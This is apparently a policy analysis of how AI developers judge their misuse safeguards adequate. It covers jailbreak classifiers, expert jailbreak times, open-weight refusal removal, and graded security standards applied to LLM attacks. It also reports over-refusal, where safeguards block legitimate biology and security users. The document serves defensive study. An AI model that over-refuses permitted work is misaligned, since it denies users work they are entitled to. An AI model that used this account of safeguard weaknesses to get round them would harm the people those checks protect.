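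Anthropic is most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Experts told Anthropic that making weapons such as nerve agents takes a long time and often fails, so a model would help mainly through repeated conversations, and an attacker would need a jailbreak that keeps working. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model much less capable, matters less. The safeguards also often block questions about a nerve agent's chemical formula, but Anthropic did not design them to keep such facts secret, because the answers are easy to find elsewhere.

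Anthropic's main defence is a pair of classifiers, themselves language models, that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower and more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards. Outside researchers earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and specialist firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks being shared or sold. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks.

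Fixing jailbreaks quickly can make a breakable safeguard much more useful. Suppose a weapons project needs six months of help from Anthropic's model, each jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to find, and Anthropic closes each one after two weeks. The project then needs 13 jailbreaks and 91 hours of expert work, and risks detection every time. But a jailbreak that Anthropic never notices could last the whole six months. Quick fixes also help less against cyberattacks, since an attacker may need only one session to find a useful flaw.

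### What Anthropic now counts as adequate

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the parts on misuse by users.

| Attacker | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training who want a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
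| A team with millions of dollars that wants a new type of weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | Even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| Anyone, including teams backed by leading states, once AI can automate AI research | Build an internal team that finds jailbreaks better than all its outside bounty hunters together | No user will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

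Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first row, but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". It makes no such prediction for the second row, where its plan is mostly to apply the 2025 protections more widely. In its policy, Anthropic therefore does not promise the level of protection against well-funded teams that it thinks is necessary.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

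Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the company's policy sets no numerical threshold for this. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

Anthropic's policy does not include cyberattacks in its list of dangerous capabilities, although the company now puts strong cyber safeguards on its most capable public model. Outsiders can see those safeguards at work, but the policy has no cyber threshold to check them against.

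### One model in two versions

In November 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions in those fields, and organisations have to apply for access. Anthropic first did this in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it offered Mythos to only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

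When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. A researcher with a harmless question therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none. An attacker also gets an answer, so the safety of this arrangement depends on the older model's safeguards and limited abilities.

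The restrictions seem to hinder most scientific users little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The restrictions mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack, such as security testers and some biologists. These users can apply to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

Developers who vet users judge the person making the requests rather than each request. This helps because a defender and an attacker may ask the same question about a software flaw, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts. Under the 2025 scheme, Anthropic checked an organisation's legitimacy, basic security and record of following the rules. It exempted the organisation only from certain classifier actions and continued to monitor its activity.

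By default, Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which makes it easier to spot someone who spreads an attack over many sessions. Some business customers can use the model without data retention until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic is less likely to notice a jailbreak on those accounts.

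### How OpenAI and Google set the level

OpenAI and Google also require stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with cyberattacks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to such harm easier, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

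The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before a model that reaches one of these levels goes on general release, Google has to make a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Both companies, like Anthropic, judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements under certain conditions if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so competition can lower OpenAI's standard too.

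OpenAI began a vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals on defensive work. OpenAI has also made a separate model for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Cyber.

### What the classifiers achieve and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's original classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%.

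An earlier prototype withstood human testers better. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The 3,000-hour result and the acceptable refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and combining them would overstate how good the defence was.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a system that runs a lightweight check on every conversation and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious conversations. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a version that ran the intensive check on everything, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. Testers attacked it for over 1,700 hours and again found no universal jailbreak.

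Low refusal rates are easier to achieve when a classifier covers a narrow topic such as biological weapons. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards, which covered more topics, triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because it counts whole sessions and includes correct alarms.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. The classifiers still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

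Franco's less favourable result for the same model covers many kinds of harmful request, while Anthropic's finding covers only the most serious jailbreaks. A buyer who wants a model that never produces anything offensive should give more weight to Franco's result. A government worried about sophisticated cyberattacks should give more weight to Anthropic's, though it would want someone else to check that finding.

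### How long experts take to find a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the outside checking of these safeguards. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but some had become much harder to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says approximately how long its expert attackers took to find them.

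| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model on different topics | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row is the source of AISI's widely reported 40-fold improvement. It compares only two models, and the attackers broke the older one with a public technique they already knew, so much of the improvement may come from fixing one known vulnerability. Davies also calls time a rough measure. But the second row supports the view that targeted work on safeguards makes a large difference, because it compares different topics on the same model.

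Davies attributes the progress to this investment rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public contest, more capable models were only slightly more robust. A developer therefore cannot expect its next model to resist jailbreaks simply because it is more capable.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in a few hours, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of hours that Anthropic's testers spent without finding one. The systems differed, and perhaps the definitions of a universal jailbreak did too, but the testers' skill probably also matters. AISI's team attacks safeguards full time, and while working with Anthropic on its classifiers it found attacks that the two organisations then worked to fix. Ten hours of that team's work may therefore reveal more than a thousand hours from occasional testers.

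Seven hours of expert work is not much for a determined group, and at $200 an hour it would cost $1,400. The protection depends more on how few people have the skill and on the chance that the developer notices their attempts. Automation could reduce the need for skill. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the hours an expert needs will be a poorer guide to how many people can attack a model.

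### The pause in November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

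The release pause has a condition but no fixed end date. It is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this delay was not a response to any specific incident.

Amodei's explanation implies that the same classifiers can be adequate for one model and inadequate for the next. A jailbreak does more harm when the model is more capable, so a developer that keeps its jailbreak success rate constant while its models improve is letting the risk rise. Anthropic's policy sets no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell from the pause how far the classifiers fell short or how much better they must become.

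### When legitimate users are refused

Biologists and security researchers have the most obvious complaint about these safeguards, which is that they raise false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the first Fable release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the older model. Anthropic admitted at the time that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, and later changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially.

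A version of Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation, using invented figures, shows why a developer might accept many false alarms. Suppose that one session in a million is an attempt to get help with a biological weapon, that one such attempt in a million would lead to an attack costing $1 trillion, and that each wrongly interrupted session costs its user $1. Wrongly interrupting 5% of a million sessions costs about $50,000, while the one dangerous attempt has an expected cost of $1 million. The safeguards are therefore worth having if they stop more than one such attempt in 20.

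Cyber safeguards are harder to justify in this way. If an attempted cyberattack has an expected cost of only $20,000 and attempts are equally rare, the false alarms cost more than the attacks. An interrupted session may also cost far more than $1 if the user is a defender repairing a hospital's network. Vetted access is therefore especially important in cybersecurity, provided that small teams and independent researchers can get it as easily as large companies. A defender who waits weeks for approval gets little benefit from the scheme during an attack.

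### Developers that set their own standard

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf adds that Amodei's concerns about AI did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market flotation.

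Karpf wrote this in September, before Anthropic disclosed the pause. Holding back a product is costly, so the pause is some evidence that a company will act against its immediate commercial interest. The main objection remains, because Anthropic chose the standard, judged that the company had not met it, and will decide when it has.

Johnson reports that outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. They may find problems that the company has missed, but this access alone does not let them stop a release. Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review roughly once a year, which covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe.

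Amodei accepts much of Karpf's case for compulsion. According to Ortutay, he has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for powers to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. He also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practice spreads without compulsion, because job candidates and customers favour responsible companies and rivals then copy them.

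AISI's comparison of companies suggests that this has not yet gone far enough. If one company's model takes five hours to jailbreak and an equally capable rival's takes 30 minutes, a sensible attacker will choose the rival's. The first company's extra work protects its reputation but does much less for the public. Letting developers choose their own standards is therefore most objectionable for the least careful developer, and a voluntary policy at the most careful one cannot fix the weaker safeguards elsewhere.

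### Open-weight models as a way round

An attacker can also avoid the classifiers by downloading an open-weight model. Anyone with the parameters can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it without outside monitoring. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The attackers the NCSC described in November 2026 were already using cheap open models.

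The usual reply is that open models are less capable, so safeguards on the best closed models still delay misuse. AISI's measurements support this for cybersecurity, but the closed models' lead is short and shrinking. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

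Defenders can do a lot in four months if they get the strongest models first. Anthropic's early access scheme for cyberdefenders is useful for this. A software company that finds and repairs a flaw in that time is safe from anyone who later finds the same flaw with an open model. The benefit depends on customers installing the repair, which many do slowly.

Delaying misuse briefly helps less in biology than in software, because vaccines, detection and medical stockpiles take longer to prepare than most software updates. Developers of open models can instead try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might restore what the developer had removed.

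## Standards and laws that grade protection by attacker effort

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when their safeguards against misuse are strong enough. In some other fields, a product has to resist an attacker of a stated strength, and an independent laboratory checks that it does. Buyers of smartcards or face recognition systems can ask for a numbered level of protection, but no such levels exist for the company with the email assistant.

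### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria (2022) is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. Evaluators measure the effort an attack takes by giving it points for each of five factors. The total is called its attack potential. The table shows some of the scores for each factor.

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, over six months 19 |
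| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The time counted for an attack includes finding the weakness as well as exploiting it. The easiest successful attack limits which of five levels of vulnerability analysis the product can reach.

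| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential | Highest level the product can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

Evaluators also search harder at the higher levels. At levels 1 and 2, they are expected to know of flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. From level 3 they also search academic research, and at levels 4 and 5 they methodically work through the product's design documents.

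To choose a level, whoever writes the product's security requirements lists the attacks that must fail, scores each one and takes the highest score.

In a Common Criteria example, users unlock a terminal with a number of four to six digits. If the rules forbid repeated digits and runs such as 3456, there are 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. An attacker who avoids triggering the lockout can make 60 guesses an hour, so needs about 42 hours on average. The attack takes no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, so it scores one point and the terminal fails at every level.

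### Scoring attacks on language models

Language models would also do badly on this scale. The jailbreak that took experts at the UK's AI Security Institute over seven hours scores only six points, all for expertise, so the jailbroken model would fail at every level. To reach level 2, it would have to withstand an expert for more than two weeks. An attack on the email assistant by a proficient attacker who spends a week practising on a purchased copy scores four.

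The scores are low because anyone can rent a model and attack it in private with an ordinary laptop. Access and equipment therefore add nothing to the score, and knowledge usually adds little. According to Common Criteria, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies, so a scheme for language models could use the same factors with different numbers.

It would also need to score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, compares the general Common Criteria table with a smartcard version that scores the two stages separately. Suppose an expert takes a month to find a jailbreak template that anyone can then paste in a minute. The general table gives the original attack ten points, enough for level 2, but someone who copies the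 template needs no time or expertise. A single total does not show this difference, which determines whether the attack can scale.

The scale suits deterministic defences better. If ordinary software prevents the email assistant from writing to outsiders, evaluators can score attempts to break that software much as they would for a firewall. A company could therefore require the software to reach a high level on the scale and assume that attackers will manipulate the model.

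### Testing face recognition against fake faces

Face recognition is the closest existing example of graded testing for a machine-learning system. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, screen or mask up to the camera to pass as another person. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether a system detects such attacks, covers how to run and report the tests. It sets no pass mark, according to *PAD Level 1 Test Report* (Brown, 2020).

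Laboratories and industry groups have added their own levels. iBeta, a US test laboratory, gives its cost limits and pass marks in *PAD Testing* (2022). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, sets the rules for its certification programme in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

| Attack level | Time limit | Skill and materials | Share of attacks that may succeed |
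|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | 8 hours | Little or no expertise, $30 for each type of attack | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 24 hours or 2–4 days | Moderate expertise, $300 for each type | 1% |
| FIDO Level A | 1 day | Layman, standard equipment | 7% or 15% for each type |
| FIDO Level B | 7 days | Proficient attacker, specialised equipment | 7% or 15% for each type |
| FIDO Level C | Over 7 days | Experts, bespoke equipment | Not tested |

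Brown gives the time limit for iBeta's Level 2 as two to four days per subject, while Borgstrom (2022), in a letter confirming that a product had passed, gives it as 24 hours. These could be the same amount of work if the 24 hours are three eight-hour working days.

Level 1 attacks typically use photographs, paper masks and short videos, while Level 2 attacks typically use silicone or resin masks. In June 2025 iBeta added Level 3, which uses custom-made, highly realistic masks and lighting arranged to suit the attack. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, an article sponsored by iBeta, reports looser limits on time and money for Level 3 but does not give the new figures.

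FIDO tests every product against six types of Level A attack and eight types of Level B attack. It awards the higher of two grades for detecting fakes if no type succeeds more than 7% of the time, and the lower grade if no type succeeds more than 15% of the time. For systems that check identity remotely, at most 7% of attacks of each type and 4% of all attacks may succeed. The laboratory makes 150 attempts with each type, so a product can fail to detect one kind of mask ten times and still pass.

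Attacks may also succeed against a device even when none did in testing. Borgstrom (2024) reports that none of 360 Level 1 attacks fooled a door-entry device. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.8%. Each type of attack was tried only 60 times, so the rate for any one type could be as high as 5%. The attempts involved only a few subjects, which makes them less informative than independent ones.

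These tests are partly adaptive. FIDO requires laboratories to tailor four of the eight Level B attacks to the product, but it also requires them to give the vendor the recipes for all the attacks well before testing. A vendor could therefore tune its system to detect those particular fakes. In real use, the attacker chooses an attack after seeing the finished product.

### A bank choosing a level

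Suppose a bank uses face recognition to approve payments on customers' phones. If an attacker's time is worth $25 an hour, an attack at iBeta's Level 1 limits costs about $230, counting eight hours of work and $30 of materials. An attack at the Level 2 limits costs about $900, counting 24 hours of work and $300 of materials.

If the bank limits each customer's payments to $500 in total, Level 2 is probably enough, because an attack using a better fake than the Level 2 test allows would cost over $900. Level 1 is too low, because an attack that costs slightly more than $230 could still make a profit.

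If the limit is $50,000, Level 2 is too low. A product can pass at that level even if 1% of attacks succeed. Five independent attempts would give the attacker a 4.9% chance of success, so $900 of effort would return $2,450 on average. The attacker could also afford far better masks than the Level 2 test includes. The bank should ask for Level 3 and require a second check, such as a security key, for large payments. It could instead lower the limit, which costs nothing to test but makes the service less useful.

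The number of attempts matters at least as much under FIDO's rules. If a product only just meets the 7% limit for one type of mask, an attacker with that mask has about a 30% chance of getting through in five attempts. FIDO allows at most five attempts in remote identity checks, so a bank that allowed more would weaken its protection.

The bank also needs to know how often the system rejects genuine customers. FIDO sets the maximum at between 5% and 7%, depending on the certificate. At a 5% rate, a bank with 100,000 genuine customers a day would reject 5,000 of them. The 2024 iBeta letter gives the attack results, but the false rejection rate is only in the full report, so the bank should ask the vendor for it.

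None of these levels covers an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the software. Biometrics specialists call this an injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection. ISO (2023) limits the standard to attacks at the camera or other capture device. FIDO requires vendors of remote face checks to document their protection against injection, but the laboratory checks only the documents.

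This is a serious gap for a bank, because a mask has to be made for each victim, whereas software for injecting videos can be reused with a new face each time. The bank should therefore ask for a separate test under the European specification CEN/TS 18099, which, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*, has its own graded levels. The latest US digital identity guidelines also add requirements for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

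### Levels for factories and model weights

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple methods and few resources. Level 3 assumes sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems, while level 4 adds extensive resources and high motivation. A factory's operator divides it into zones and sets a target level for each. A company could divide an AI system in the same way and set a higher target for the software that makes payments than for the model that drafts summaries.

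In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND propose five levels of protection against theft of a model's parameters. The first should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The third should stop about ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and the fifth should stop a state's highest-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 people and $1 billion. Someone who steals the parameters gains white-box access and can then develop attacks on the model in private, although the levels do not measure how hard the model is to fool.

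### Rules that do not name a level

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Article 13 requires them to tell customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. But neither article sets a scale for measuring these levels, so one provider could report a test on a fixed set of inputs while another reports weeks of adaptive attacks.

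At the bank, Article 15 would cover a model that assesses whether people are creditworthy. It would not normally cover the face check, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm people are who they claim to be. It would not normally cover an ordinary email assistant either.

The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

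The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282, to support Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard could therefore have more influence than the Act's wording on how much testing companies do.

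ETSI, another European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025, covering systems from design to disposal. Developers must assess threats and test a system's security before release, and ETSI recommends using independent testers. But the requirements do not specify how long the testers should spend or what they should know, so two companies could both comply after very different tests.

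The 2025 taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST is voluntary guidance and sets no levels either. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A company could use these categories to write a threat model, then add limits on the attacker's time and money to make it testable.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because language models do not enforce a separation between commands and data. Developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack that hides commands in data sent to a database, by keeping the two separate. For prompt injection, the NCSC advises developers to limit what a manipulated model can do and to monitor for attacks. It suggests that a language model may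 be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

### When a level goes out of date

The main difficulty with grading is that a certificate records how hard an attack was on one date. Suppose the easiest attack on a product takes an expert three months and needs no special access or equipment. That attack scores 16 points, so the product can reach level 3. If a new AI tool then lets a proficient person do the same work in a week, the score falls to 4 and the unchanged product no longer qualifies for any level.

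Common Criteria notes that freely distributed tools can reduce the expertise an attacker needs. FIDO similarly expects to change its ratings as knowledge of an attack spreads. In 2023 it added deepfake videos to Levels A and B. A layman can now use a cheap tool to animate a face from one photograph, and this counts as a Level A attack, the level for attacks that should take less than a day.

The product may also change. Brown warns that a modified system may not produce the same results, and iBeta's letters name the exact software version tested. Some vendors have asked iBeta to retest their products. iBeta (2025) retested a face check from the identity company Yoti to confirm that it still met Levels 1 and 2, and iBeta (2026) did the same for a product from VU Security. Because the vendors requested these retests, a buyer cannot assume that other vendors have them done.

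Updates complicate certification more for connected products than for smartcards. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often hard to update, whereas manufacturers regularly patch connected devices. A customer who delays a security update to keep using the certified version may be less safe than one who installs it. AI products can change even faster if the developer updates the safeguards after each new jailbreak. An annual certificate for one version would then be out of date for most of the year.

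The same level can mean different things at different laboratories. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, describes Level B attacks as taking one to three days to prepare, whereas FIDO allows up to seven. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* reports that the laboratory BixeLab made 100 attacks of four types on an Oz Forensics product. Mobile ID World's *Incode Says Deepsight Cleared iBeta's Toughest PAD Test on iOS and Android* reports 900 attacks in an iBeta test at the same level. Neither product made an error, but if the attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 3% against the Oz Forensics product and 0.3% against Incode's.

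BixeLab warns that people compare and summarise Level 3 results without the test conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*. A certificate can also leave out known weaknesses. FMV, the Swedish authority whose certification body applies Common Criteria, explains that evaluators need to report only the remaining weaknesses that an attacker one category stronger could exploit. A product that passes at level 2 may have other weaknesses that no one has looked for.

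### The case for grading anyway

A dated level is still more useful than a vendor's claim that its product is "robust" or blocks 99% of attacks. The vendor must state how much effort the product withstood, and the buyer can compare that with the value of what the product protects. The bank needed the limits on time and money to choose between Level 2 and Level 3.

Levels also give customers a simple way to demand stronger protection. iBeta says that banks tell face-recognition vendors which test they require. This gives vendors a commercial reason to pay for protection that customers could not easily check themselves.

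Vendors may work towards passing the test rather than improving protection. iBeta lets clients retry after failing, so a pass may follow earlier failures that the buyer never hears about. Retries are reasonable if the vendor has fixed a real weakness, but less so if it has only learned to detect the laboratory's masks. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret and inventing new ones for each test.

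A graded claim for the email assistant would need more detail than a number. A vendor could report that ten skilled testers failed to make the assistant send private email to an outsider, although each had a copy of the product, full knowledge of its defences, 80 hours and $1,000 of AI assistance. The report should also give the product's version and the share of legitimate messages it blocked. The claim should expire after six months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or someone publishes a successful attack.

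If one of the testers succeeds after 30 hours, the vendor should publish that figure instead. The wholesaler might still buy the product, since few people would spend 30 hours to read its invoices. The law firm would know to restrict what the assistant can open.
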